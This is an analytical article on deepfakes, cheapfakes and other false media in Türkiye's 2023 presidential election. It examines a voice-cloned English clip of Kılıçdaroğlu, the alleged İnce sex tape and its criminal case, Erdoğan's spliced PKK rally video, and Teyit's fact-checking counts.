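# Deepfakes and AI-generated media in Türkiye's 2023 elections

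## The 2023 election and how much of its false media was made with AI

Türkiye held presidential and parliamentary elections on 14 May 2023 and a presidential runoff on 28 May. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had governed for two decades, won the runoff. False and altered media circulated throughout the campaign, and part of the press described the vote as an early example of a national election shaped by deepfakes, which are fake media of real people made with machine learning. In *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble*, published in Fortune the day after the first round, Meyer (2023) wrote that historians would remember the elections above all for "tech-powered disinformation". Most of that reputation came from an alleged sex tape of the candidate Muharrem İnce and an edited video that Erdoğan showed at a rally. The records of Turkish fact-checkers give a partial picture of how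 much of the campaign's false media was made with AI.

Four candidates stood for president. Erdoğan ran for the People's Alliance, led by his Justice and Development Party (AKP). The Nation Alliance of six opposition parties backed Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, leader of the Republican People's Party (CHP), and promised to restore the parliamentary system that a 2017 referendum had replaced with a strong presidency. The smaller ATA Alliance backed Sinan Oğan, a nationalist. The fourth candidate, İnce, had run for the CHP in 2018 but had since left to found the Homeland Party. He withdrew on 11 May, too late to take his name off the printed ballots.

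Several polls in early May put Kılıçdaroğlu slightly ahead. In the first round, Erdoğan took 49.52% of the vote, Kılıçdaroğlu 44.88%, Oğan 5.17% and İnce 0.43%. Nobody passed 50%, so the top two went to a run-off, which Erdoğan won by 52.16% to 47.84%, according to *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election*, a case study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

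Many voters followed the election on social media, largely because they lacked news outlets they trusted. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders estimated that the government controlled 90% of domestic media, a figure Elci (2023) cited for Euronews in *AI content is meddling in Turkey's election*. Erkan Saka, who teaches journalism at Istanbul Bilgi University, told the magazine Wired that people who cannot find a good source go to social media and probably meet disinformation there. Gülin Çavuş, co-founder of Teyit, an independent Turkish fact-checking organisation set up in 2016, said much the same to Deutsche Welle (Steinwehr, 2023, *Turkey's voters 'are more vulnerable to disinformation'*). But Saka also thought that observers overrate online trolls. He pointed out in Wired's *Deepfakes, Cheapfakes, and Twitter Censorship Mar Turkey's Elections* (2023) that the mainstream press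 reaches more people and that much of it favours the president.

A deepfake is video, image or sound of a real person, made or altered with machine learning to seem authentic. A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing, such as cutting, splicing or pasting, without machine learning. Even a crude one can fool more people than a deepfake. In May 2023, both Elci and the news site Turkish Minute called Erdoğan's rally video a deepfake, although it was a cheapfake that joined two existing pieces of footage. A good deal of false media is neither a deepfake nor a cheapfake, because an old video with a new, false caption needs no editing.

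### Kılıçdaroğlu's warning

The CHP was talking about deepfakes well before İnce withdrew. Around midnight on the night of 1–2 May, Kılıçdaroğlu posted what he called his final warning on Twitter. He addressed Fahrettin Altun, head of the presidency's Directorate of Communications, and three of Altun's staff, and accused them of seeking a deal with "the dark web world" that would leave them at the mercy of other countries' spy services. "Pulling a Cambridge Analytica is beyond your capacity boys!" he added, referring to the British consultancy that had used Facebook data to target voters. The post, as translated in Al-Monitor's *Turkey's opposition warns against deepfakes ahead of fateful elections* (2023), does not mention deepfakes. Özgür Özel, a deputy chairman of the party, mentioned them later on 2 May, when he told HaberTürk television of a tip that officials were discussing fake audio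 recordings with people on the dark web. The same day, the journalist Murat Yetkin reported, citing a senior CHP source, that the plan also included hacking pro-opposition websites. Kılıçdaroğlu, who was campaigning in the eastern city of Van, gave no details.

On 4 May, Kılıçdaroğlu told KRT television that the other side had made agreements with hackers abroad, had paid them in Bitcoin, and could now alter sound and images to use against him, according to IntelliNews' *Kilicdaroglu warns of armed elements and deepfake videos* (2023). Global Voices' *In Turkey, election manipulation abounds ahead of May 14 vote* (2023) reported that Tuncay Özkan, a CHP member of parliament, expanded on these suspicions on the Fox channel. Altun called the accusation slander and said that his office fought disinformation.

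The party offered a tip, an unnamed source and its leader's word as evidence. None of these reports mentions a payment record, a named hacker or a sample recording. A secret arrangement of this kind would be hard to document, so the lack of proof does not refute the claim, but it remains one campaign's allegation against another.

Some accounts, including Teyit's review of the election, *The State of Information Disorder* (2023), date the warning to 11 May instead, most likely because they confuse it with a second post. On that day, hours after İnce withdrew, Kılıçdaroğlu wrote in Turkish and Russian to "Dear Russian friends" and accused them of being behind deepfake content and tapes that had just come out, as Al-Monitor's *Turkey's Kilicdaroglu accuses Russia of creating 'deepfakes' against opposition* (2023) reported. His first post, nine days earlier, had predicted fakes by Erdoğan's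 officials. He gave no more public evidence for the second accusation than for the first. He told Reuters that he had evidence, Meyer noted, but DFRLab found that he had supplied none with his posts, and the Kremlin rejected the charge.

### The clip of Kılıçdaroğlu speaking English

The clearest confirmed deepfake of the campaign appeared within a day of the first warning, and it made Kılıçdaroğlu look good. In the video, he seemed to deliver his candidacy speech in perfect English. Its creator, a Twitter user with 11 followers, @ytc06, said in a statement quoted by Elci, "I constantly experiment with AI to learn about new functionalities." The user described cloning Kılıçdaroğlu's voice and using it for an English version of the speech, but didn't mention altering the picture. Voice cloning uses a machine-learning model to imitate a person's voice, and the model can then speak words the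 person never said.

The first post carried a disclaimer, but viewers took the clip for real, evidently because the copies that went viral did not make the disclaimer clear enough. One viewer promised "grandpa" to make him president. *Türkiye'de Yapay Zekânın Dezenformasyon Karnesi* (Karakoç Keskin, 2025), a study of AI-made disinformation, records that the video was online by 1 May and drew thousands of interactions, and reproduces a copy from TikTok. Two days after the clip appeared, Teyit published a check that identified it as AI-generated, pointed to the original disclaimer and concluded that the maker had not meant to fool anyone. Turkish fact-checkers routinely use AI-detection software as well as looking for the original or its maker, and in this case the maker's own explanation leaves little to dispute.

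The classification stands despite the good intentions, because a machine-learning system produced the voice of a real politician and people believed it. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told Elci that satirical material can pass for real once it loses its context, particularly with an audience that wants to believe it. He also said that politicians are easy subjects because so much footage shows them sitting still and talking straight into a camera.

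Some of the campaign's AI-made media was not presented as real. In March the independent outlet 140journos published two imagined futures for Türkiye, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney and text from ChatGPT. In one, a retired Erdoğan drinks tea in a robe. Hostile voice cloning, which the CHP had feared, is easier to find after the election than during it. In January 2024, before that year's local elections, a fake campaign video used a clone of the voice of Istanbul's CHP mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, to make him seem to boast that he had "hijacked" metro projects the AKP had begun, Duvar English reported in *AI-generated voiceover in fake campaign video targets Istanbul Mayor İmamoğlu*.

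### What Teyit counted

The fullest record of misinformation across the whole campaign is the review that Teyit published in September 2023. Between 1 January and 31 May, the organisation produced 201 analyses on the election. It checked claims circulating in social and traditional media in 151 of them and statements by politicians in the other 50.

Staff selected the two groups differently. For the 151, they reviewed suspicious items they had found or others had reported, and prioritized them by viral reach, importance and urgency. For the 50, they followed party leaders, spokespeople, and politicians who were especially influential at the time or had more than two million Twitter followers, and prioritized subjects such as the economy and national security. In both cases, they chose only claims that could be settled using open sources.

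Of the 151 claims, 140 were false, eight unsubstantiated, two true and one mixed. Teyit labelled the false claims by type, and a claim could have more than one label. The most common label was "false connection", with 49 claims, which means attaching a photograph, video, quotation or headline to an unrelated event. "Manipulation", with 46, means distorting true information or images by selecting, adding or removing parts. The other labels were "misleading" (34), "fabrication" (32), "false context" (19), "imposter accounts" (9) and "parody" (4).

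None of these labels identifies the tool used to make the media. The second most-read of the 151 checks concerned an image of Erdoğan embracing Melih Gökçek, a former mayor of Ankara. It is labelled "manipulation" and "parody", which could apply equally to a pasted photograph or an AI-generated one. The table therefore doesn't show how many of the items were deepfakes, though the 46 manipulations were certainly not all deepfakes. The size of the first category, false connection, is still informative because a false connection typically needs no new media. After the run-off, for example, a video supposedly showed crowds celebrating Erdoğan's victory at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, but the footage was old and from an unrelated event. The claim drew at least 98,000 engagements on Twitter, the most of any election claim that Teyit listed for that platform.

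Teyit also sorted 108 of the 140 false claims by which political alliance, or which alliance's presidential candidate, they attacked or helped. The last row shows a left-wing alliance that included the main pro-Kurdish party and had no presidential candidate of its own.

| Alliance | False claims against it | False claims in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nation Alliance (Kılıçdaroğlu) | 44 | 8 |
| People's Alliance (Erdoğan) | 22 | 16 |
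| ATA Alliance (Oğan) | 12 | 2 |
| Labour and Freedom Alliance | 3 | 0 |

(The published figures add up to 107, one short of the stated total.) Twice as many of these claims attacked the opposition bloc as attacked the government bloc, and twice as many favoured the government bloc as favoured the opposition. These counts do not measure which side lied more, because the target of a false claim does not show who made it. Teyit says its method cannot identify the worst offender.

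Akcinaroglu, Karakoc and colleagues, in *An Exploration of the Influence of Misinformation and Deterring Technologies*, coded 184 items in Teyit's archive from 1 February to 20 May. They found that misinformation targeted pro-government and anti-government politicians at comparable rates, whereas Teyit had found a two-to-one imbalance. Their sample also covered topics beyond the election, such as the February earthquakes and the economy. They put disputes within parties, including İnce's break with the CHP, in a separate category, which was the third largest. Either choice could narrow the gap. The imbalance therefore depends partly on the selection and the coding, and Teyit's ratio should not be taken to describe the whole campaign.

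### Cheapfakes, with at least one exception

In a section of the review headed "not quite deep, but cheap", the team reports that during the campaign it encountered cheapfakes made with simple tools "rather than deepfake videos". The examples are doctored images that place Kılıçdaroğlu beside Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), or beside Fethullah Gülen, the cleric whom the government blames for the 2016 coup attempt. Teyit says the rally video overshadowed all the other cheapfakes. Can Semercioğlu, who worked at Teyit, gave Wired a similar list: statements out of context, distortions, manipulation and cheapfakes.

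Taken literally, this contradicts Teyit's own check of the English clip four months earlier. The review does not mention the clip, so any explanation is a guess. The team may have been thinking of face-swapped video and not counted a cloned voice, or it may have set aside an experiment that its maker had openly labelled. The evidence supports the executive summary's more careful wording, that the season saw "a prevalence of 'cheapfakes'". Deepfakes were rare among the items Teyit checked, but there was at least one.

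Çavuş's interview with Deutsche Welle is a weaker contradiction than it seems. On the eve of the vote she said that this election had brought new kinds of disinformation, "like deepfake videos". But when Steinwehr asked for a story that had struck her, she named no deepfake and chose the rally video, which she described as "actually a montage". The interview also came two days after İnce had said that a deepfake was driving him out of the race, when the word was in wide use. A passing remark from that week should weigh less than a review of five months' work. Elci's statement that "many" of the more than 150 election claims Teyit had debunked by then were deepfakes should also weigh less, because the article gives no count and applies the word to the rally splice.

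The sample favours viral items, so it is well suited to catching a deepfake that millions of people are sharing in public. It cannot give the share of AI-made items among all the false media in circulation, because nobody knows how much went unreported or spread only in small circles. It also cannot show how many people saw or believed a given fake. Teyit had no technical means of scanning whole platforms, treated its engagement figures as minimum estimates, and noted that suspicious posts often disappeared before anyone could study them. A deepfake good enough to raise no suspicion would not have entered the sample. The rule about open sources also excludes some of the most damaging material. For example, the review lists several checks of false claims about İnce and his party, but none of the alleged tape.

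Later academic work does not establish how much of the election's false media was made with AI. Akcinaroglu and colleagues report no figure for AI. Karakoç Keskin counted AI-made items by searching four Turkish fact-checking services, including Teyit, for the phrase "yapay zekâ" (artificial intelligence). The search covered January 2023 to August 2024, with the start date chosen to include the election, and left 114 items after exclusions. Only 31 were mainly about politics, including six investment scams that used a politician's face and voice and four items about wars. Karakoç Keskin gives no separate total for the election months, but names the English clip and mentions similar examples from that period without listing them.

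Four fact-checking services together recorded 31 AI-made political items over twenty months, a period that also included the 2024 local elections. As a rough comparison, Teyit alone labelled 46 election claims as manipulation in five months. The search would have missed any check that used the word "deepfake" but not "yapay zekâ" (artificial intelligence), so the true number of AI-made items may be somewhat higher.

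## The alleged sex tape and Muharrem İnce's withdrawal

Teyit's list of fact-checks does not include the alleged tape of Muharrem İnce. The main evidence about it comes from İnce's statement, press coverage and a later criminal case.

İnce had spent most of his career in the CHP. He entered parliament in 2002 and tried to take the party leadership from Kılıçdaroğlu in 2014 and 2018, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish opposition candidate Muharrem Ince drops out of election race* (2023). Kılıçdaroğlu still nominated him for president in 2018. İnce lost to Erdoğan but won about 30% of the vote, a share the CHP had not reached in such an election for decades. His relations with the party soured after the defeat, and in 2021 he left and founded the Homeland Party, arguing that the CHP had strayed from the ideals of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder.

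İnce entered the 2023 race about two months before the vote. Opposition supporters accused him of splitting the anti-Erdoğan vote, and some called him Erdoğan's pawn or said the AKP was paying him to stay in. İnce, 59, presented himself as a younger alternative to the 74-year-old Kılıçdaroğlu, according to DW's *Turkey election candidate drops out, putting Erdogan at risk* (2023). When he refused to stand aside, several of his party's parliamentary candidates and provincial members resigned or withdrew in support of Kılıçdaroğlu, as Duvar English reported in *İnce withdraws from presidential race three days left to elections*. His support also fell from a peak of roughly 10% to almost 2% in some polls, according to The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023).

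Much of the false material about İnce repeated the charge that he was secretly working for Erdoğan. A forged receipt showed an AKP member sending him 10 million lira, about half a million US dollars at the time. Teyit's check of the receipt drew almost 35,000 views and was the sixth most-read of its 151 checks of election claims. Teyit also rated as false a video in which İnce supposedly promised to support Erdoğan, and a claim that he had mentioned the CHP 189 times and the AKP only 17 times in one broadcast. In one day, it found four Twitter accounts that impersonated Homeland Party politicians and announced their resignations, mostly on the grounds that the party had "deviated from its goal". Neither the accounts nor the receipt required AI. Real members were resigning in the same weeks, which must have made the false announcements easier to believe.

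By 10 May, sexual images that supposedly showed İnce were circulating on Twitter. Kılıçdaroğlu phoned him late that evening, offered his support and said there was still a place for him at the opposition's table, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Homeland Party leader İnce withdraws from presidential race*. İnce, who was ill, had already missed two days of rallies.

İnce withdrew the next day outside his party's headquarters in Ankara and gave several reasons. He said that for 45 days people had attacked his reputation with forged receipts, pictures of cars he did not own and fake sexual images, while the police, prosecutors and journalists did nothing. He conceded that his attempt to offer voters a third way had failed. He expected the opposition to blame a defeat on him and wanted it to have "no excuses when they lose the elections". His critics had claimed that he could not pull out because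 he had taken Erdoğan's money, and he presented his withdrawal as proof that they were wrong. He endorsed nobody and asked every household to give his party one vote in the parliamentary election.

The images had surfaced by the evening before İnce withdrew, so they probably influenced the timing. Their effect on the decision itself is harder to judge, because İnce did not rank his reasons and had already lost most of his support, which gave him grounds to quit without any tape. The Guardian focused its headline on the tape, whereas Duvar English put his remark about excuses in its opening summary. Both are fair to what he said, though it was the tape that brought the election wide attention.

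### What the word "deepfake" rests on

The Guardian's reporter used the word "deepfake" to paraphrase İnce, but it does not appear in the passages of his statement that these outlets quoted. The Guardian quoted him as saying that the footage came from "an Israeli porn site" and that "It's not real." In Duvar English's translation, he said that someone had taken an image from such a site and "montaged my head". Daily Sabah quoted him as speaking of doctored videos. The Guardian article also called Erdoğan's spliced rally video a "deepfake".

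İnce's description fits a deepfake and a cheapfake equally well. In a face-swap deepfake, a machine-learning model learns a person's face from many pictures and redraws it onto someone else's body, frame by frame, matching the movements and lighting of the original. In a cheapfake montage, an editor cuts out a head and pastes it over another. This takes minutes with a still picture but is laborious with video, so it matters which people saw. The reports differ on this point. Duvar English reports İnce speaking of an image, Daily Sabah reports him speaking of videos, and Turkish Minute's *Court rejects indictment on ‘sex tape’ scandal* describes "images purported to be a sex tape".

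Neither Teyit's review nor any of these press reports mentions a forensic examination, which could have shown whether the tape was fake. Hürriyet Daily News calls it fake, and Turkish Minute calls it "fake" in one paragraph and "allegedly fake" in another, but neither gives technical grounds.

If İnce was right about the source, the original footage exists, and comparing the two would show a different head on the same body, so detection software would not be essential. None of the reports identifies that footage or cites anyone who authenticated the images or could explain who had shot them, when and where.

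Deepfakes have made denials such as İnce's harder to weigh. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains when the existence of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine material as fake. When convincing video was expensive to forge, people caught on camera had trouble claiming that the footage was invented, but now almost anyone can plausibly make that claim. This also hurts honest people, because they respond to false accusations with the same words a liar would use. Nearly everyone who faces an embarrassing accusation denies it, so a denial alone barely changes the odds that the accusation is true.

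None of this is a reason to think the images of İnce were genuine. The people who published them bear the burden of proof and have not met it. İnce also gained no obvious benefit from calling them fake, since he left the race. His case shows how hard it is to prove that an image is fake when nobody produces the original, and it would be wrong to cite it as an example of a politician escaping real evidence.

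The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, now describes the İnce affair with some caution. It groups the affair with other manipulated media from the election campaign under Incident 544, whose title begins "Alleged Use of Purportedly AI-Generated and Manipulated Media". The description refers to a "purported sex tape" that "reportedly contributed" to İnce's withdrawal. But the entry also lists "deepfake technology developers" among those involved, and it names both Erdoğan's supporters and actors aligned with the Russian government as deployers of the material. Those listings cover 22 press reports about several different items, so they do not establish who made the İnce images.

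### Who was responsible

İnce blamed Fethullah Gülen's followers, whom the government calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organization (FETÖ), and said opposition supporters had spread the material. Binali Yıldırım, a former prime minister and deputy chair of the AKP, also called the affair a FETÖ tactic.

The accusation had a precedent. In May 2010 Deniz Baykal, then leader of the CHP, resigned four days after a sex tape of him appeared online, and Kılıçdaroğlu succeeded him. More tapes followed in 2010 and 2011, of senior figures in the Nationalist Movement Party. Daily Sabah (2017) reported that prosecutors later alleged that Gülenists in police intelligence hid cameras and sound recorders in 12 places in the politicians' homes and offices. An Ankara court accepted an indictment of 171 suspects, including Gülen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara court accepts indictment over opposition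 tape scandal*. The 2010 operation, as prosecutors described it, relied on secret filming rather than AI. İnce told reporters that if real images of him existed, someone must have taken them secretly, but that there were none.

Precedent shows that the tactic is possible, but little evidence ties the movement to the 2023 images. According to Turkish Minute, İnce's suspicion came from a Twitter account that promoted the video under the name of Ali Yeşildağ, a former Erdoğan ally now wanted by the Turkish authorities. Days before the election, Yeşildağ had accused Erdoğan of corruption in YouTube videos aired by Cevheri Güven, an investigative journalist exiled in Germany. But Yeşildağ said at the time that he had no accounts on other platforms. If that is true, an impostor ran the Twitter account. Turkish Minute notes that the movement denies responsibility for the 2016 coup attempt, but includes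 no response from it about the tape.

Tuğrulcan Elmas, who researches social media manipulation, drew a different conclusion from the same account. He suspected an operation by the ruling AKP because the account had previously used other names and had targeted members of the opposition. An account's past behaviour is better evidence than its profile name because it is harder to fake, but it is still indirect. An account can change owners, private supporters of a party can attack its opponents without instructions, and whoever promotes a video may not have made it. Güven went further and claimed that Erdoğan's administration had planned the scandal to divide the opposition. He had a personal interest in the matter because prosecutors were accusing him of a part in it, and Turkish Minute reports no proof for his claim.

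Motive does not help much in identifying who was responsible either. Commentators expected İnce's exit to benefit Kılıçdaroğlu, which gave the AKP a reason to want İnce to stay in the race. Erdoğan said he was sad about the withdrawal and wished İnce "had continued until the end", which could reflect innocence or mere politeness. But the AKP could have benefited if the scandal turned İnce's supporters against the CHP.

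Kılıçdaroğlu blamed Russia in his post of 11 May to "Russian friends", writing, "Get your hands off the Turkish state." Meyer suggested a possible motive, which was that Erdoğan's habit of causing division within NATO suited Vladimir Putin during the war in Ukraine. But Kılıçdaroğlu published no evidence with the post, and the Kremlin denied the accusation. Of the various accounts, this one has the least public evidence behind it, because it does not even identify a particular Twitter account.

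### The criminal case

The Ankara chief prosecutor opened an investigation on 11 May, the day İnce complained that nobody had acted. The following week the authorities detained 17 people and sought warrants for four others, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *17 suspects detained over fake İnce videotape*. The suspected offences were blackmail, threats, forgery of documents, illegally obtaining and spreading personal data, and violation of privacy. Eleven of the 17 went before a judge, and three of them were under arrest by the time the newspaper published *Three arrested over fake İnce videotape*. The reported offences did not include publicly spreading false information, which parliament had made a crime seven months earlier.

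These charges do not show how the images were made. The forgery charge, for example, could refer to the bank receipt, and neither article specifies which document the prosecutor meant.

The prosecutor then drafted an indictment against suspects including Güven and the owner of a Twitter account called Ankara Kuşu, Turkish Minute reported, citing DW's Turkish service. The prosecutor charged Güven with leading an illegal organisation, among other crimes. The account's owner faced charges of tampering with evidence, aiding an armed terrorist organisation without belonging to it, insult, and obstructing a political rival's activities.

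After the run-off, the Ankara 19th High Criminal Court rejected the indictment. The judges found too little evidence to try the two men together and no substantial evidence linking the account owner to the alleged terrorist organisation. They also found that the prosecutor had not clearly described the events that made up the crimes. They asked for more information on those links and on which acts had supposedly aided the organisation, and allowed for separate trials if the prosecutor could supply the evidence.

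The rejection sent the file back to the prosecutor. It was not an acquittal, and the reported reasons do not concern whether the images were real, pasted together or made with AI. A trial on those charges might not have settled that question either, because it would have centred on membership of, and help for, an organisation. It remains unclear whether the prosecutor filed a new indictment or whether any court has reached a verdict.

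### The effect on the vote

Before the vote, DW suggested that İnce's withdrawal could give Kılıçdaroğlu a clear victory, and The Guardian thought that İnce's small share had been enough to guarantee a run-off. A run-off took place anyway, mainly because Sinan Oğan won more than 5% of the vote.

Erdoğan finished 0.48 points short of half the vote. İnce's name was still on the ballot, votes for him still counted, and he received 0.43%. If all of those voters had chosen Erdoğan, he would have reached 49.95%, still short of a majority. If they had all stayed home, he would have received about 49.7% of the remaining votes.

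The table estimates what would have happened had İnce stayed in the race. A Metropoll survey cited by DW found that 49% of his support would go to Kılıçdaroğlu and 22% to Erdoğan. Meyer put İnce at under 2% in the polls, while Duvar English mentioned pollsters who had him below 4%. The table uses 2% and 4% as upper limits and returns to İnce the votes he would have lost by withdrawing. It assumes that the remaining 29% of his departing supporters went to Oğan.

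| Candidate | Actual first round | If İnce had won 2% | If İnce had won 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdoğan | 49.52% | 49.17% | 48.73% |
| Kılıçdaroğlu | 44.88% | 44.11% | 43.13% |
| Oğan | 5.17% | 4.71% | 4.13% |
| İnce | 0.43% | 2.00% | 4.00% |

The Metropoll split is rough. In a poll of 2,000 people, for instance, a candidate on 2% has only 40 supporters, and a figure of 49% among them has a margin of error of about 15 points. The main result does not depend on this split, however. When a candidate's supporters move to his rivals or stay at home, no rival's share of the vote can fall, so İnce's former supporters cannot have cost Erdoğan a first-round victory by moving elsewhere. Kılıçdaroğlu was 5.12 points short of a majority, so even a 4% candidate's entire vote would not have been enough for him. İnce could not have stood in the run-off, which Erdoğan won by more than four points.

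This arithmetic covers only İnce's own supporters. The scandal may also have affected people who never intended to vote for him, for example by putting them off the opposition or off voting altogether. Erdoğan fell only 0.48 points short of 50%, so such an effect could have decided whether there was a run-off. If the affair drove away about one in a hundred of the people who would otherwise have voted for him, he would have won in the first round without it. It is just as possible that the affair brought him votes and that he would have finished further from 50% without it. None of the coverage cites a survey that asked voters about this. The day after the first round, Meyer said the difference İnce's departure made was "hard to tell", and that is still true of these indirect effects.

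## The edited video that Erdoğan showed at his Istanbul rally

Far more evidence survives about the video that Erdoğan showed at a rally four days before İnce withdrew. Copies are public, fact-checkers found where its footage came from, and Erdoğan eventually defended it on television.

The rally took place on 7 May at Istanbul's disused Atatürk Airport and aired live on television. Global Voices reported that, as the video started, Erdoğan told the crowd his opponents were walking shoulder to shoulder with the PKK. "Look, this is very important," he said, as translated in Duvar English's *President Erdoğan displays montage video to link CHP and PKK* (2023). Turkish Minute noted that he did not tell his supporters the video had been altered.

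The 14-second clip opens with a close-up of a smiling Kılıçdaroğlu calling on voters to come to the ballot box together. It then cuts to Murat Karayılan, a founder and top commander of the PKK, in military dress. He appears to repeat Kılıçdaroğlu's "come on" (*haydi* in Turkish) while a group of militants claps. Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song plays over both scenes, so the militants seem to be clapping along to it. Finally, a picture of Kılıçdaroğlu appears over the militants, according to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail. Anyone who had not seen the original advertisement could easily mistake the clip for a Kılıçdaroğlu campaign film with a PKK commander in it.

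### Where the footage came from

Ünker and Sparrow (2023) traced both halves of the video in *Fact check*, an article for Deutsche Welle. They found the first half in a scene that begins 37 seconds into an advertisement on Kılıçdaroğlu's verified YouTube channel. His words, the movement of his right arm and the young people behind him all matched the edited video, though the editor had cropped the picture to a close-up. In the original, the next shot shows two women leaving a building, and neither Karayılan nor the PKK appears in the advertisement.

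For the second half, they searched online for similar images of Karayılan in uniform and found a video that Firat News Agency, a Kurdish outlet, had published with an article dated 15 August 2021. In it, Karayılan talks about the start of the PKK's armed struggle more than three decades earlier. Reuters gave a different source, a video posted about ten months before the rally in which militants cheer their jailed leader, Öcalan. The two dates are about a year apart. The editor may have used two PKK videos, one of Karayılan and one of the cheering militants, or Reuters may have found a later upload of the same material. Both dates are before the 2023 campaign, so the militants cannot have been clapping to the campaign's song.

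The clip is a cheapfake, since both halves come from real recordings. Ünker and Sparrow concluded that it did not appear to be a deepfake, although several Turkish media outlets had argued that it was. Duvar English still called it a deepfake in its text, under a headline that called it a montage. After the election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2023), a programme of the German Marshall Fund think tank, wrote that the government had used "deepfake technology". It presented this video as the most notorious example of the government's deceptive content, but the editing it described was ordinary splicing.

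DFRLab describes Karayılan as saying "come on" at the earlier event, and none of the published checks mentions artificial sound. A cloned voice would make the clip partly a deepfake.

### How it spread and how far the correction reached

The clip was circulating on social media in early May, before Erdoğan showed it at the rally, according to Teyit, and some news websites then ran it under the headline "CHP-Qandil Collaboration". Qandil is the mountain area in northern Iraq where the PKK has its base. None of the fact-checks identifies who made the clip or first posted it.

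Teyit published its analysis within hours of the rally and labelled the claim a "fabrication", a label it gave to no other statement by Erdoğan in its election review. Another Turkish fact-checker, Doğruluk Payı, published a check on 8 May, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a searchable catalogue of fact-checks. Reuters reported on the editing on 12 May, and Deutsche Welle published the first version of its debunking before the vote on 14 May. Voters could have found at least four debunkings before the first round. But on 11 May Erdoğan repeated the message in a televised meeting with students, saying that Kılıçdaroğlu had the head of the terrorist group behind him. Teyit says that the misleading editing attracted little attention until he played the footage again at a later rally.

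Teyit's correction reached 337,783 people on Twitter and 7,566 on Facebook. Teyit collected these figures on 27 July, so they may include people who saw the posts only after the election. The review also gives 165,619 engagements for the tweet, but its stated engagement rate of 4.90% implies about 16,550. There is no published figure for the television audience on 7 May, so the correction's reach cannot be compared directly with the broadcast's. Reuters put the crowd at the airport in the hundreds of thousands, so the crowd alone may have outnumbered the people the tweet reached.

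Teyit also checked Erdoğan's claim that 1.7 million people attended the same rally and rated it an exaggeration. By the end of May, that check had a reach of 597,921 on Twitter and 44,158 views on Teyit's website. The check of the Karayılan clip is not among the site's ten most-viewed checks of politicians' statements, the tenth of which had 6,587 views. So Teyit's readers opened the article about the crowd size at least six times as often as the one about the PKK video.

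People who saw the clip on television were also unlikely to see the correction. The Alliance for Securing Democracy argued that traditional media mostly reached committed Erdoğan supporters, while many other Turks got their political news online. Between 1 April and 11 May, the state broadcaster TRT gave Erdoğan's campaign 49 hours of airtime and Kılıçdaroğlu's 32 minutes. DFRLab found that on election day the pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit attacked Teyit and Doğruluk Payı, alleging that their founders had ties to the PKK and the Gülen movement. Readers who believed this would have had a reason to dismiss both organisations' checks of a video about the PKK.

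The CHP may have made matters worse by not acting on its own campaign team's warnings. In July 2023 the journalist Altan Sancar reported for the news site Diken that the team had warned the party's leadership about the clip's rapid spread and its "risk of reaching millions of people", and wanted well-known party figures to attack it in harsh language. The leadership reportedly replied that it would do what was necessary after winning the election, according to Duvar English's *CHP ignored warnings about montage video during election campaign*. This is one journalist's account of internal discussions, and Kılıçdaroğlu did respond publicly. On 9 May he asked how someone in the president's chair could "stoop this low", according to the AFP report *Disinformation adds dark note to pivotal Turkish election* (Banet, 2023). Three days later he called the video a lie in an interview with Reuters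 and warned young people on Twitter about "doctored content". Presidential officials declined to comment to Reuters.

### Erdoğan's defence

The video became a national controversy on 22 May, six days before the run-off, when Erdoğan gave an interview on TRT. Abdülkadir Selvi, a columnist close to the government, asked him to explain his remark that "they filmed videos with them". Erdoğan answered that Kılıçdaroğlu had videos with people in Qandil, according to Bianet's *Erdoğan acknowledges Kılıçdaroğlu-PKK video may be fabricated* (2023).

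His next words became famous in several translations. The New Arab's *Turkish opposition leader sues Erdogan ahead of runoff* (2023) reproduces a tweet with a Turkish transcript of part of his answer, "Ama montaj, ama şu, ama bu", roughly "be it a montage, be it this, be it that". He then insisted that the filming had taken place. Bianet translated the phrase as "Manipulated or not", and Duvar English as "Doesn't matter if it's a montage or not". Duvar English's version is a fair paraphrase, although Erdoğan did not literally say that it did not matter.

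By itself, the phrase dismisses the question of editing without quite admitting that the video was edited. Daily Sabah's *Erdoğan slams continued PKK support for Kılıçdaroğlu* (2023) reports that he admitted it the next day at a rally in Sivas, where he called the video the work of "a couple of witty youths" and added that "the message is clear". The newspaper, which supports the government, also described the footage as heavily edited from two separate videos. In Duvar English's translation, Erdoğan spoke of "our young people", which suggests that he regarded the makers as supporters, but he named nobody.

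In his defence, Erdoğan claimed that Kılıçdaroğlu had filmed videos with the PKK and that PKK members had used videos to support Kılıçdaroğlu. Nothing but the clip itself supports the first claim, and the clip's source footage refutes it. The second claim is more plausible. Daily Sabah reported that several senior PKK members had openly backed Kılıçdaroğlu and had praised the prospect of "ending the AK Party fascism". It did not name them or say when they had spoken, so a reader cannot check whether they endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu or only wanted Erdoğan gone. The presidential spokesman, İbrahim Kalın, made the same argument, saying that the elements in the video were "real" and that the proper question was whether PKK members had issued such statements. The CHP denied collaborating with the PKK, but that denial did not address whether PKK figures had expressed a preference.

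The pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. Erdoğan often equated the party with the PKK, but the HDP was a legal party that held seats in parliament and denied links to the PKK. Its endorsement is not evidence of what PKK commanders had said.

Even if Karayılan sincerely endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu, the clip would not be authentic, because it showed him apparently joining in with a Kılıçdaroğlu advertisement, which he had never done. The splice also made the two men look like partners in one production, whereas anyone can endorse a candidate without his consent. Kalın was right that the elements were real, but the editor combined them deceptively. If the campaign had genuine videos of PKK commanders backing Kılıçdaroğlu, it could have shown one of those instead.

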